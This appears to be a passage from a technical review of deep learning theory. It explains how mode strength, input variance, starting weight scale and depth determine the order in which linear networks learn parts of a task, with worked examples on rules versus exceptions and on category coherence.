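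### Deeper networks

A network with $L$ weight matrices has $L$ weights along each mode instead of two. Suppose that all of them start equal, and call their common value $a$, so that the learned strength of the mode is $u=a^L$. The gradient on one weight is multiplied by the other $L-1$ weights, which gives

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=a^{L-1}\left(s-a^L\right).$$

The chain rule turns this into an equation for the learned strength:

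$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=L\,u^{\,2-2/L}\,(s-u).$$

With $L=1$ this is the single-layer equation, and with $L=2$ it is the logistic equation. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely, 2019) studies the same equation but rescales the loss to remove the factor $L$, which only changes the units of time.

With two layers, a small mode grows by a constant percentage per unit of time. With three or more layers, this percentage increases as the mode grows, so a mode that gets slightly ahead pulls further ahead of the others.

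Suppose two modes have strengths 1 and 0.9, and both start at a learned strength of $10^{-6}$. When a network has learned 90 percent of the stronger mode, it has learned 67 percent of the weaker one if it has two layers, and about 0.1 percent if it has three.

Gissin and colleagues turned this difference into a theorem. They call learning incremental if the stronger mode passes a fraction $f$ of its final strength, at least three quarters, while the weaker one is still below a fraction $p$, at most one quarter. Let $r=s_1/s_2$ be the ratio of the stronger to the weaker mode, and let $u_0$ be the starting strength of both. Incremental learning requires

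$$u_0\le p\,s_2\left(\frac{p}{rf}\right)^{\frac{1-p}{r-1}}\ \text{for } L=2,\qquad u_0\le p\,s_2\left(\frac{r-1}{r-p}\right)^{\frac{L}{L-2}}\ \text{for } L\ge3.$$

They also proved lower bounds of the same general form. As the two strengths become more similar, $r-1$ approaches zero and the permitted starting strength shrinks. It shrinks exponentially in the two-layer formula, where $r-1$ is in the denominator of an exponent, but only as a power of $r-1$ in the formula for deeper networks.

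The table shows the largest starting weights for which the stronger mode is 90 percent learned before the weaker mode, which has strength 1, is 10 percent learned. These values come from solving the equation directly.

| Ratio of strengths | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.026 | 0.24 |
| 1.1 | $6\times10^{-11}$ | 0.045 |

Both networks learn in stages from ordinary small starting weights when the modes are well separated, but only the deeper network does so from practical starting weights when the modes are similar.

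Gissin and colleagues proved these bounds for a toy model in which each input feature has one weight, raised to the power $L$, and the features are uncorrelated. For two layers, they extended the result to gradient descent with finite step sizes. In experiments with larger models, such as three-layer diagonal and convolutional linear networks, the larger values also grew first.

However, deeper networks take longer to start learning. In the example with strengths of 1 and 0.9, the two-layer network needs about $8\tau$ to learn 90 percent of the stronger mode, and the three-layer network needs about $100\tau$. In general, the initial wait grows as $\ln(1/u_0)$ for two layers and as $u_0^{-(1-2/L)}$ for $L > 2$ layers.

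Skip connections, which let a signal bypass some layers, shorten this wait. Zhang and colleagues trained four-layer linear networks from small weights and found that networks learned faster when their connections skipped more layers. The skipped layers can stay near zero while the others learn, so the network behaves like a shallower one. All the networks still learned in stages.

### What theorists have proved

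The first escape from a saddle point is the best-established part of the theory for fully connected linear networks with general random starting weights. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) studied very wide networks of any depth, whose starting weights have variance $w^{-\gamma}$, where $w$ is the width. Training starts close to a global minimum and far from any saddle point when $\gamma$ is below 1 (the kernel regime), and close to a saddle point and far from any global minimum when $\gamma$ is above 1.

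One conjecture is that training from extremely small starting weights visits a series of saddle points of increasing rank. A theorem about the path between the first two saddle points supports this, and numerical experiments support the rest.

Proofs that cover every stage need stronger assumptions. *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* (Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien, 2019) considers a two-layer network whose starting weights are already aligned with the modes of $\Sigma_{yx}$, as in the exact solution.

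When time is measured in units that grow with $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ and the starting weights shrink to zero, a mode of strength $s$ jumps from zero to its final value at time $1/s$. For the example with strengths 4 and 2, the jumps come at 0.25 and 0.5. After $k$ jumps, the network computes the best possible map of rank $k$ until the next jump.

Gidel and colleagues also proved a version for ordinary gradient descent. The learning rate must be below $1/(2s_1)$ and small compared with the gaps between successive strengths. They explain that with larger steps, the algorithm could not distinguish some of the modes.

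Their proof allows correlated inputs with unequal variances, as long as the principal directions of the input covariance match the input directions of the modes up to a small error. They measured the departure from this condition in three image datasets on a scale from 0 (the condition holds exactly) to 1, and found 0.028 for MNIST, 0.030 for CIFAR-10 and 0.17 for ImageNet.

Saxe and colleagues' assumption that the input covariance is the identity matrix gave values of about 0.7 on all three. Gidel and colleagues describe the improvement as two orders of magnitude, but these figures give a factor of about 25 for MNIST and 4 for ImageNet.

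The aligned start is harder to justify than the condition on the data. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) points out that exact solutions for linear networks, going back to Fukumizu (1998), rely on a "balanced" start, a special relation between the weights of neighbouring layers. Random Gaussian weights do not satisfy this relation, but very small ones can come close because it holds when all the weights are zero.

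*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) extends the analysis of two-layer networks beyond the first escape. It finds that, in the limit as the starting scale of the weights shrinks to zero, some modes remain and the others vanish. The resulting points are fixed points of the loss, and the paper argues that they are strict saddles, where the loss curves downward in at least one direction.

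For networks with more than two layers, *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) still lists a proof covering all of training as an open problem. Zhang and colleagues identify one obstacle, which is that nobody has worked out how close the weights must be to an invariant manifold for training to reach the saddle point on it before the weights drift away.

### Complete proofs for diagonal networks

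The theory is most developed for diagonal linear networks, in which each input feature has its own separate chain of weights. With two layers, the model is linear regression with each coefficient written as a product of two weights or the square of one. The features can still be correlated, so learning one can change the gradient on the others.

Berthier (2023), in *Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks*, described the whole path of gradient flow as the starting weights shrink to zero. Let $\theta_i$ be the coefficient of feature $i$, $r_i$ its correlation with the output and $M_{ij}$ its correlation with feature $j$. The coefficients obey

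$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=\theta_i\Big(r_i-\sum_jM_{ij}\theta_j\Big).$$

Biologists use equations of this form, called Lotka-Volterra equations, to model populations of interacting species. A coefficient that starts at zero stays at zero, as an extinct species would. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ fixed points, one for each set of features, and each is the best fit that uses only those features. Berthier proved that the network stays near one of these fits, jumps to another when it adds a feature, and ends at the best overall fit.

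Berthier's proof assumes that every feature is positively correlated with the output and that no two features are positively correlated with each other. These conditions imply that there are at least as many training examples as features. Berthier calls the second condition a strong restriction but does not expect incremental learning to depend on it.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) also proves that the entire path jumps from saddle to saddle, and gives an algorithm that calculates each saddle and the time of each jump. The algorithm resembles LARS, a statistical method that builds a regression by changing its set of active features step by step. In this setting, a learned feature can return to zero when others take over its role. Training ends at the solution whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values.

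Correlations between features also affect the order in which a network learns them. Berthier notes that if the features are uncorrelated and equally strong, a diagonal network learns them in order of how much each reduces the loss. In his simulation with four correlated features, the last feature the network learned had the second-largest coefficient in the final solution and reduced the loss more than any other.

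## Which statistic sets the order when inputs are correlated or weights start large?

"Covariance strength" can mean the variance of an input direction (an eigenvalue of $\Sigma_x$), mode strength (a singular value of $\Sigma_{yx}$), or an eigenvalue of the network's kernel, a function that measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. When the inputs are whitened and the weights start small, only mode strength varies, so the ambiguity doesn't matter. With other data or starting weights, one of the other two quantities can set a different learning order.

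### The speed of a single mode

Suppose first that $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_{yx}$ share their input directions, so that the input directions of different modes are uncorrelated. Let $v$ be the input variance along a mode's direction. As before, $a$ and $b$ are the lists of weights that carry the mode into and out of the hidden layer, and $u=a\cdot b$ is its learned strength. Without crosstalk, the two-layer equations give

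$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=\left(\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert b\rVert^2\right)(s-vu).$$

The mode stops growing at $u=s/v$. The order of learning depends on the factor in front, $\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert b\rVert^2$.

If the weights start small and aligned, this factor is $2u$. While $u$ is small, the mode grows exponentially at rate $2s/\tau$, and the input variance has almost no effect. In a single-layer model, the factor is 1 because there is no second layer of weights. The distance to $s/v$ then shrinks at rate $v/\tau$, which doesn't depend on the mode strength.

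In a wide network with large random weights, $a$ and $b$ are long but nearly at right angles. Their dot product is small compared with their squared lengths, so a slight change to each is enough to learn the mode. The factor therefore stays close to its starting value $C$, which is about the same for every mode. The network behaves like the single-layer model trained $C$ times faster and learns input directions in order of variance.

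Jarvis and colleagues give the full solution for small aligned weights. From a starting strength $u_0$, a mode reaches half its final value at

$$t_{\text{half}}=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{v\,u_0}-1\right).$$

The variance appears only inside the logarithm. Gidel and colleagues found that, in the limit where the starting weights go to zero, the variance does not affect the timing, only the final value.

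### An example in which the order reverses

Take two uncorrelated inputs with variances 1 and 0.25. Each feeds its own output, the first with weight 1 and the second with weight 8. The mode strengths are $1\times1=1$ and $8\times0.25=2$, so the input with the smaller variance has the stronger mode.

| Model | Half-learning time, variance 1 and strength 1 | Half-learning time, variance 0.25 and strength 2 |
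|---|---|---|
| Single layer | 0.69 τ | 2.77 τ |
| Two layers, starting strength 0.001 | 3.45 τ | 2.25 τ |
| Two layers, large random weights with $C=100$ | 0.007 τ | 0.028 τ |

The two-layer network with small weights learns the second input first, and the other two models learn it last. "Learned" here means the fraction of the final weight reached. In the single-layer model, the second weight is the larger of the two throughout training, but it has to move eight times as far to reach its final value.

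The reversal also depends on the starting strength. If both modes of the two-layer network start at 0.2, they reach half their final values at 0.69 τ and 0.92 τ, so the network learns the high-variance input first. The order changes at a starting strength of about 0.1.

None of these orders has to match the order in which modes matter for the loss. Learning a mode lowers the loss by $s^2/(2v)$. If the second input's weight is 3 instead of 8, its strength is 0.75, and learning it lowers the loss by 1.125, compared with 0.5 for the first input. The two-layer network still learns the first input first, at 3.45 τ against 5.34 τ, so the map it computes between the two steps is not the best rank-one map. Gidel and colleagues describe the stages as the best maps of increasing rank. This holds when the modes have the same order by $s$ as by $s^2/v$, for example when all the variances are equal.

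The task that Jarvis and colleagues studied has the same structure but is less artificial. In one version, each of eight examples has three binary features and its own input neuron. The network must reproduce some of the features and switch on an output neuron specific to the example. Their formulas give a strength of 1.125 for each feature that appears in the output and 0.375 for each feature that does not. All three have the same input variance, 1.125, so a single-layer model half-learns all of them at 0.62 τ. A two-layer network starting from 0.001 half-learns the features that appear in the output at 3.1 τ and the others at 7.7 τ.

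### When the two matrices do not share directions

The equation for a single mode fails if the input directions of different modes are correlated. Suppose two inputs have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and

$$\Sigma_{yx}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_x=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Judging from $\Sigma_{yx}$ alone, the first input goes with the first output and the second input with the second output. The correct map nevertheless needs all four weights:

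$$\Sigma_{yx}\Sigma_x^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}8/3&-4/3\\-2/3&4/3\end{pmatrix}.$$

A network with small weights begins with the stronger mode. Once it has learned a weight $u$ from the first input to the first output, the correlation that it still has to learn is

$$E=\begin{pmatrix}2-u&-u/2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The entry $-u/2$ was zero at the start. It becomes nonzero because the second input tends to be high when the first one is, so the first output is now partly predictable from the second input. The network has to correct for this, so the hidden neurons that carry the first mode also start to subtract the second input.

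In the limit of small starting weights, the network's first output on the plateau is $2.63x_1-1.59x_2$ and its second is $-0.80x_1+0.48x_2$. The remaining mode has strength 1.12 instead of 1 and mixes both inputs and both outputs. The modes of $\Sigma_{yx}$ no longer grow independently, and their strengths no longer give exact learning times.

Input correlations affect the first step less than the later ones. While the weights are tiny, $W\Sigma_x$ is negligible whatever $\Sigma_x$ is, so Zhang and colleagues' theorem about the escape from zero requires no condition on the inputs.

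For the rest of training, Gidel and colleagues showed that a mismatch of size $m$ between the two matrices causes an error in the weights of at most $m\,e^{ct^2}$ for some constant $c$. This bound grows very quickly with time, and small starting weights lengthen training, so to prove that the modes appear one at a time, they had to let the mismatch shrink faster than any power of the starting strength. A real dataset has a fixed mismatch, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but the small mismatches they measured on images make the result plausible there.

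### The kernel regime

In the kernel regime, each weight moves so little that the output changes almost linearly with the weights. Take a network $f$ with one output. The kernel of two examples $x$ and $x'$ is

$$K(x,x')=\sum_i\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_i}\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial w_i},$$

where the sum runs over all the weights. If the weights barely move, $K$ barely changes either. The list $e$ of errors on the $P$ training examples then obeys

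$$\tau\frac{de}{dt}=-\frac1P\,K\,e,$$

where $K$ now stands for the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of examples. The part of the error along an eigenvector of $K$ decays exponentially, at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. The correct outputs determine how much error lies along each eigenvector, but they have no effect on how fast it disappears.

For a two-layer linear network with one output, the kernel is

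$$K(x,x')=h(x)\cdot h(x')+\lVert W_2\rVert^2\,x\cdot x',$$

where $h(x)=W_1x$ is the hidden activity. Large random weights in a wide hidden layer roughly preserve dot products up to a constant, so the kernel is close to a multiple of $x\cdot x'$. Its nonzero eigenvalues are then proportional to those of $\Sigma_x$. In a linear network of this kind, following the kernel and following the input variance are the same thing. In a nonlinear network, the kernel depends on the architecture as well, and its eigenvalues can rank the parts of a task differently.

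Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the training of two-layer linear networks exactly between the kernel regime and the regime of separate stages. They varied the relative scale $\lambda$, the amount by which the second layer's squared weights exceed the first's. For a single aligned mode, $\lambda=b^2-a^2$, which stays constant during training. Since $(a^2+b^2)^2=(b^2-a^2)^2+4a^2b^2$, the equation for a mode with whitened inputs becomes

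$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=\sqrt{\lambda^2+4u^2}\,(s-u).$$

With $\lambda=0$, this is the logistic equation, and stronger modes appear earlier. If $|\lambda|$ is much larger than $2s$, the square root is nearly constant, and every mode grows as $s(1-e^{-|\lambda|t/\tau})$. All modes then reach a given fraction of their final strength at the same time. A difference in scale between the layers can therefore produce exponential learning even if one layer starts very small.

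Dominé and colleagues found that their formulas matched simulations with $\lambda$ equal to −2, 0 and 2. They also proved that, for networks with as many inputs as outputs, the kernel stops changing as $\lambda$ grows without limit. The layer with small weights still takes on the structure of the task, but it contributes too little to affect the kernel.

A network with unequal numbers of inputs and outputs can leave the kernel regime during training. Suppose it has more inputs than outputs, a hidden layer as narrow as the output, and first-layer weights that start much larger than the second-layer weights. The hidden layer then responds only to the part of the input that the starting weights select, and the correct map usually needs other parts. Dominé and colleagues found that such a network first fits what it can with a nearly fixed kernel, then changes its first layer after a delay. The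 delay is longer when the imbalance between the layers is greater.

Their exact solution assumes whitened inputs, so it can't show directly whether the kernel regime follows the input variance. Experiments on images test this more directly.

### Principal-component bias in deep networks

The directions in which the inputs vary independently are their principal components. Hacohen and Weinshall (2021), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, proved that very wide linear networks of any depth begin by learning these components in order of variance, whatever the labels are. They used ordinary random starting weights, whose variance is about one over the layer's width. Individual weights are then small, but a list of a thousand of them has a length of about 1, so in a two-layer network $\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert b\rVert^2$ starts at about 2 for every mode. For $L$ layers,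 the distance that remains along component $j$ shrinks at each training step by the factor

$$1-\mu\,d_jL,$$

where $\mu$ is the learning rate and $d_j$ is the component's variance, summed over the training examples. This is the single-layer result with training sped up $L$ times.

The theorem covers only an initial stretch of training, so Hacohen and Weinshall measured how long its assumptions held. In linear networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, the matrices that multiply the gradient stayed close to the identity for much of training. The output-side matrix began to drift shortly before the networks reached their best test accuracy, but the input-side matrix did not. When only the output-side matrix drifts, the input variances still control the speed of learning.

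Hacohen and Weinshall then trained ten linear networks on photographs of cats and dogs. Along high-variance components, the weights converged faster and the differences between networks disappeared faster. The best weights are often larger along low-variance components, as in the reversal example, but the order was the same after they corrected for this. The order disappeared when they whitened the images.

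The experiment with shuffled labels is the best evidence that mode strength did not set the learning speed. Two-layer linear networks took longer to fit shuffled labels than correct ones on natural images, but fitted both at the same rate on whitened images. Shuffling weakens the link between images and labels, so it tends to reduce the mode strengths in $\Sigma_{yx}$. A network starting from very small weights should therefore still fit shuffled labels more slowly after whitening. If input variance sets the speed instead, the difference should disappear, because whitening makes all the variances equal.

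The evidence from nonlinear convolutional networks is more mixed. Hacohen and Weinshall scored each cat or dog image by how early 100 such networks classified it correctly, and counted the leading principal components a linear classifier needs to get it right. The correlation between the two was −0.93, so images that needed fewer components tended to be learned earlier. Accuracy on test images reduced to 1 or 10 components peaked within a few epochs and then fell, while accuracy on images with 100 or 1,000 components kept rising.

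However, whitening affected the learning order of nonlinear networks much less than that of linear ones. In linear networks, it largely removed the agreement between separately trained groups in the order they learned images. In a deep convolutional network, most of the agreement remained, although it fell by about half for the fastest-learned fifth of the images. Hacohen and Weinshall conclude that input variance matters most early in training and that other factors gradually take over.

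They also question whether $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_{yx}$ share directions in most datasets, as Gidel and colleagues assume. Gidel and colleagues argue that a classification task has so few classes that the matrices need to share directions in only a small part of the input space. Shared directions would not show which account is right, because the matrices share directions in the reversal example and the learning order there still depends on the starting weights.

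### The scale and structure of the starting weights

Zhang and colleagues trained linear networks with 100 hidden neurons on a task with three modes, whose strengths were in the ratio 1 to 1/2 to 1/3. When the random starting weights had equal variance in every direction, increasing their scale gradually shortened the plateaus, because training passed further from the saddle points. At intermediate scales the plateaus were faint, but the networks still learned maps of approximately increasing rank.

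By contrast, large starting weights of low rank still led to plateaus and sudden drops in the loss in the experiment described earlier. But when the starting weights had exactly the rank the task required, the loss fell quickly with no plateaus. The network still ended with low-rank weights fitted to the task, which the kernel regime does not produce, so a smooth exponential loss curve is not enough to show that a network is in that regime.

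Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the distance from the starting weights to the invariant manifolds of narrow networks determines how strongly a network adapts its features to the task. Relative scale and low rank would then matter because they change this distance. Large random weights are almost certainly far from all these manifolds, which would explain why networks that start from them usually learn without distinct stages.

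## Does the theory remove the contrast between frequency and simplicity?

Mode strength depends on both how often items occur and how widely they share properties, so we can calculate whether a two-layer linear network with small starting weights learns a rule or an exception first. But the answer also depends on how the inputs represent the items, and some kinds of simplicity don't affect mode strength.

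### How frequency and sharing combine

Suppose that $n$ items share $k$ properties. Each item has its own input neuron and appears in a fraction $p$ of the training examples. The part of $\Sigma_{yx}$ that describes these items has $k$ rows and $n$ columns, and every entry is $p$. It has a single mode, with strength

$$s=p\sqrt{nk}.$$

Doubling the frequency of every item doubles a pattern's strength, but doubling the number of items that share the properties raises it by only 41 percent. A pattern therefore needs four times as many items to make up for each being half as common. For this simple kind of data, the theory predicts the tradeoff between frequency and sharing before any training.

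Now suppose each item also has $j$ properties that no other item has. The shared mode then has strength $p\sqrt{nk+j}$, and the modes that distinguish the items have strength $p\sqrt{j}$. If the items are equally frequent, the shared mode is always stronger. Saxe and colleagues prove a similar result for clusters of items with randomly generated features. The structure shared by a cluster is stronger than the structure specific to each item, provided that the cluster has at least two members. An exception can therefore be learned before a rule only if it is more frequent than the rule's instances or has more properties.

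Mode strength also explains some of the preference for smooth functions. Saxe and colleagues consider items arranged in a ring, where neighbours have similar features, as adjacent months have similar weather. The modes are waves around the ring, and the strongest have the lowest Fourier frequency. A network would therefore learn the broad difference between summer and winter before the differences between one month and the next.

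Mode strength is also linked to rank. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong, adding the strongest remaining mode lowers the loss most, so it gives the best map of the next rank, which is also the next saddle point.

### A rule and an exception

Suppose 100 regular items share one property, and each appears in 0.1 percent of the training examples. The strength of the rule is then $0.001\times\sqrt{100}=0.01$. One exceptional item appears in 0.8 percent of the examples and has a property of its own, which gives a mode of strength 0.008. The remaining examples involve other inputs and outputs.

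The rule has the stronger mode, even though each regular item appears one-eighth as often as the exception. If the exception appears in 1.2 percent of the examples, its strength is 0.012 and the network learns it before the rule.

This answers whether to count regular verbs separately or together. Here the strength of the rule is the geometric mean of the two frequencies. Each item has frequency 0.001 and all the items together have frequency 0.1, so the strength is $\sqrt{0.001\times0.1}=0.01$. Other networks and inputs correspond to different counts.

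| Network and inputs | Count that matters for the rule | Exception comes first above |
|---|---|---|
| Single layer, one input neuron per item | Frequency of each item | 0.001 |
| Two layers, small weights, one input neuron per item | Geometric mean of the two | 0.01 |
| Two layers, small weights, plus an input neuron that all regular items share | Total frequency, approximately | 0.1 |

The single-layer network learns each item separately, at a speed proportional to that item's frequency. It half-learns the exception after 87 τ and the regular items after 693 τ, which fits the simplest frequency explanation. A hidden layer lets the regular items speed up one another's learning, because they all strengthen the same weights to the shared property.

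About a third of English past-tense forms in running text are regular, and a typical list contains about 4,000 regular verbs. If those verbs were equally common, the two-layer calculation would give *-ed* a strength of about 0.005. A network with one input neuron per verb would then learn *-ed* after any irregular verb that made up more than about 0.5 percent of past-tense forms. Real regular verbs vary in frequency, which makes *-ed* stronger than this estimate.

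### When the strongest mode is not the best fit

The thresholds in the table assume extremely small starting weights. The rule needs a weight of 1 from each of 100 input neurons, so its learned strength must reach 10, while the exception's must reach only 1. From a starting strength of 0.000001, a two-layer network half-learns the rule at 806 τ and the exception with frequency 0.008 at 863 τ. From a starting strength of 0.001, it half-learns the exception first, at 432 τ, and the rule at 460 τ. It half-learns both at the same time from a starting strength of about 0.0001.

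Unequal frequencies also break the link between strength and rank, even in the limit of tiny starting weights, because a more frequent item has a larger input variance $v$. Learning the rule lowers the loss by $s^2/(2v)=0.05$, and learning an exception with frequency $p$ lowers it by $p/2$. The best rank-one map therefore captures the rule unless the exception appears in more than 10 percent of the examples.

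However, once the exception's frequency passes 1 percent, the network learns it first. At 2 percent, the network learns the exception, which lowers the loss by 0.01, before the rule, which would lower it by 0.05. In this range, what the network learns first is neither the most widely shared pattern nor the best simple fit.

The same mismatch occurs in networks that combine data from two sensors. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) describes how a network that starts near zero first reaches a point where it uses only one sensor. The statistics of the data determine which sensor it uses, and this need not be the one that lowers the loss more. In the paper's toy example, the network first learns the sensor that lowers the loss less. The paper calls this "superficial modality preference", a term from earlier work.

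### Adding a shared input

Suppose that the regular items also share an input neuron, which is on whenever any of them appears. The correlation between this neuron and the shared property is 0.1, the total frequency of the regular items. The strength of the rule rises from 0.01 to

$$\sqrt{0.01^2+0.1^2}\approx0.1005.$$

Adding one input neuron makes the rule ten times stronger, although the items, their frequencies and their properties are unchanged. An exception would now have to appear in just over 10 percent of the examples to be learned first, almost exactly the threshold for the best rank-one map.

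The shared neuron also lets the network generalize to new regular items. Its weight to the shared property ends up at 0.99, so the network predicts the property almost in full for a new item that activates the neuron, without any training on that item. With only separate input neurons, the network outputs nothing for a new item.

An input that marks the past tense would be on for both regular and irregular verbs. If *come* makes up 0.8 percent of the examples and the regular verbs 10 percent, the first mode links the tense input to *-ed*, and the network at first produces *comed* almost as strongly as *helped*. It learns *come* last, using the input neuron for *come* to cancel the wrong ending, and the error halves about every 90 τ.

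This explains how a network can overregularise a frequent verb, but it does not match the usual account, in which children say *came* correctly before they say *comed*. A network that started with small weights and this input would not have that early stage of correct use.

### Finding a category among noise

In the examples so far, every item either has a property or lacks it. Real categories are less clear-cut. Saxe and colleagues calculated how strong a category must be for a linear network to detect it among random features.

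Their data consist of $N_o$ items and $N_f$ features. A category contains $K_o$ of the items and $K_f$ of the features. A category feature occurs in a member with probability $p_{\text{in}}$, and every other combination of item and feature occurs with a lower probability $p_{\text{out}}$. They define the coherence of the category as

$$C=\text{SNR}\,\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}},\qquad \text{SNR}=\frac{(p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{out}})^2}{p_{\text{out}}(1-p_{\text{out}})},$$

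where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio.

To derive the formula, they subtract the background rate from every feature and rescale it so that the random entries have variance $1/N_f$. The category then adds a single mode of strength

$$\theta=\frac{(p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{out}})\sqrt{K_oK_f}}{\sqrt{N_f\,p_{\text{out}}(1-p_{\text{out}})}}.$$

The noise has its own modes, and a weak category cannot be distinguished from them. For very large datasets, random matrix theory shows that the learned modes overlap with the true category only if $\theta^2$ is greater than $\sqrt{N_o/N_f}$, or equivalently $C>1$. Below this threshold, a sufficiently wide network can still memorise every item, but none of its modes represents the category.

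The number of members and the number of shared features contribute equally to coherence. A feature's frequency within the category matters only relative to its frequency outside it. For example, a feature that appears in 90 percent of members and 90 percent of other items adds nothing to coherence.

Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on a dataset of 1,000 items and 1,600 features containing three categories that were invisible in the raw data. A linear network learned three strong modes, and its hidden activity separated into three clusters. Sorting the items and features by their positions on these modes revealed the categories as blocks. In simulations with many settings, recovery accuracy followed a single curve when plotted against $C$.

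They describe the threshold as permissive. At an SNR of 1 ($p_{\text{in}}=0.6$, $p_{\text{out}}=0.2$), a category of 40 items and 40 features in a dataset of this size has a coherence of 1.26. They say a network can easily learn such a category, but their formula gives an overlap of only 0.43, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the learned and true feature directions. A category of 80 items and 80 features has a coherence of 5.1 and an overlap of 0.88.

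The definition avoids a circularity in earlier accounts of categories, where finding a category's members requires knowing which features matter, and finding those features requires knowing the members. Because a mode pairs a set of items with a set of features, the network learns both together.

The strength of a pattern therefore depends on the whole dataset. Saxe and colleagues illustrate this by adding one property, *brightly coloured*, to the canary and the rose. In the earlier table of seven properties, this changes the third mode from a contrast between the canary and the salmon to a contrast between the two bright items and the two dull ones, with a strength of 1.36. The salmon's properties are the same as before, but the network now uses different modes to distinguish it from the other items. Neither the frequency nor the simplicity of a single fact is enough to predict when a network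 will learn it.

### Skills that differ only in frequency

Michaud and colleagues' bit-counting experiment used many subtasks that differed in frequency but not in difficulty. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) derived learning times for a version of this task, called multitask sparse parity.

Each input contains control bits, which indicate one of five skills, and a string of 32 random bits. To perform a skill, the network must determine whether three particular bits contain an odd or an even number of ones. The frequency of skill $k$ is proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, so later skills are rarer, and a larger $\alpha$ makes the frequency fall faster with $k$.

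The solvable model has one built-in function $g_k$ for each skill. It returns the correct answer, 1 or −1, when the control bits ask for skill $k$, and 0 otherwise. The model multiplies each function by two trainable weights and adds the results:

$$f=\sum_k a_kb_k\,g_k.$$

Only one function is nonzero for any input, so the skills do not interact. If $P_k$ is the frequency of skill $k$ and $S$ is the size of the correct output, the learned strength $R_k=a_kb_k$ follows the same S-shaped curve as a mode of a linear network:

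$$\frac{R_k(t)}{S}=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{S}{R_k(0)}-1\right)e^{-2\eta P_kSt}},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In the terms of the linear theory, each skill is a mode with strength $P_kS$ and input variance $P_k$. All the skills have the same final value $S$, so their learning times are exactly inversely proportional to their frequencies if they start equally small. This was an assumption in one version of Michaud and colleagues' model, and here it follows from gradient descent. With $\alpha=0.6$, the fifth skill takes 13 times as long as the first.

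Nam and colleagues compared these predictions with a two-layer nonlinear network that had 1,000 hidden neurons. The network has to learn each skill from the raw bits, so it learns more slowly than the model. To account for this, they fitted one slowdown factor, 22, to a network trained on a single skill. The adjusted model then predicted when a network trained on all five skills would begin to learn each one.

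The real network took longer to finish learning each skill because it uses several neurons per skill, and these neurons learn at different speeds. A transformer, the attention-based architecture behind most language models, learned skills in a similar order. With $\alpha=0.9$, the time its skill strength took to reach 5 percent grew in proportion to $k^{1.9}$, as the model predicts.

In experiments that varied the width of the hidden layer, networks too narrow to learn every skill generally learned the most frequent ones, just as a narrow linear network learns the strongest modes. But the results differed between runs, and some networks learned a rarer skill in place of a more common one.

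These experiments support the equation for a single mode, but they cannot show that mode strength predicts learning order better than frequency does. The skills are equally complicated, so mode strength and frequency predict the same order.

If the inputs are raw random bits, no single bit is correlated with whether three bits contain an odd number of ones. Every entry of $\Sigma_{yx}$ is then zero, and the linear theory predicts no learning order. The skills have nonzero mode strengths only because Nam and colleagues used the correct answers as features.

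The slowdown factor of 22 represents the difficulty of discovering those features. If one skill depended on two bits and another on five, the model would predict equal learning times at equal frequencies unless each skill had its own factor. Simplicity would affect the learning order through these factors, and Nam and colleagues measured their factor instead of deriving it from the data.

### Short descriptions and high rank

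The identity map, which copies its input to its output, is among the simplest functions to describe. But for 100 inputs it has rank 100, the highest possible, and a fully connected linear network needs 100 hidden neurons to compute it.

If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong, the identity map has 100 modes of strength 1. A rank-one map with the same sum of squared weights has one mode of strength 10. From a starting strength of 0.001, a network half-learns the rank-one map after 0.46 τ and the identity after 3.45 τ, about seven times as long. The network learns the rank-one map first even if its weights are arbitrary numbers with no short description.

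A network also does not have to learn the identity map in stages. Zhang and colleagues found that equally strong modes appear together, so the network does not learn simpler versions of the function first. If the inputs have different variances, the network learns to copy the high-variance directions first, so the stages depend on the data.

A common definition of simplicity that doesn't refer to a network is description length, the length of the shortest set of instructions that produces a function. This measure agrees with rank in some cases. The rule "regular verbs take *-ed*" has a short description, and it has rank one if a single output represents the ending. But the identity map has a short description and a high rank, while an arbitrary rank-one map has a long description. The function that checks whether three bits contain an odd number of ones is also easy to describe, but it has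 no mode in the raw inputs. A theory based on mode strength therefore cannot explain every observation that networks learn "simple" functions first, unless "simple" means low rank.

In other cases, only frequency matters. Two items that each have one property of their own give two rank-one modes, whose strengths are the items' frequencies. The items have the same description length and rank, so they differ only in frequency. The skills that Nam and colleagues study are an example in a nonlinear network.

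### Encoding and architecture

There is a good case that the theory removes the contrast between frequency and simplicity. In a linear network with small weights and fixed inputs and outputs, both contribute to mode strength, a single quantity that determines learning order and that we can calculate before training. This also explains why frequency and simplicity each predict learning order in some experiments. Networks learn equally difficult skills in order of frequency, and equally frequent items in order of how widely they share their properties. Unlike frequency or simplicity alone, mode strength also predicts which is learned first when a rare rule competes with a frequent exception.

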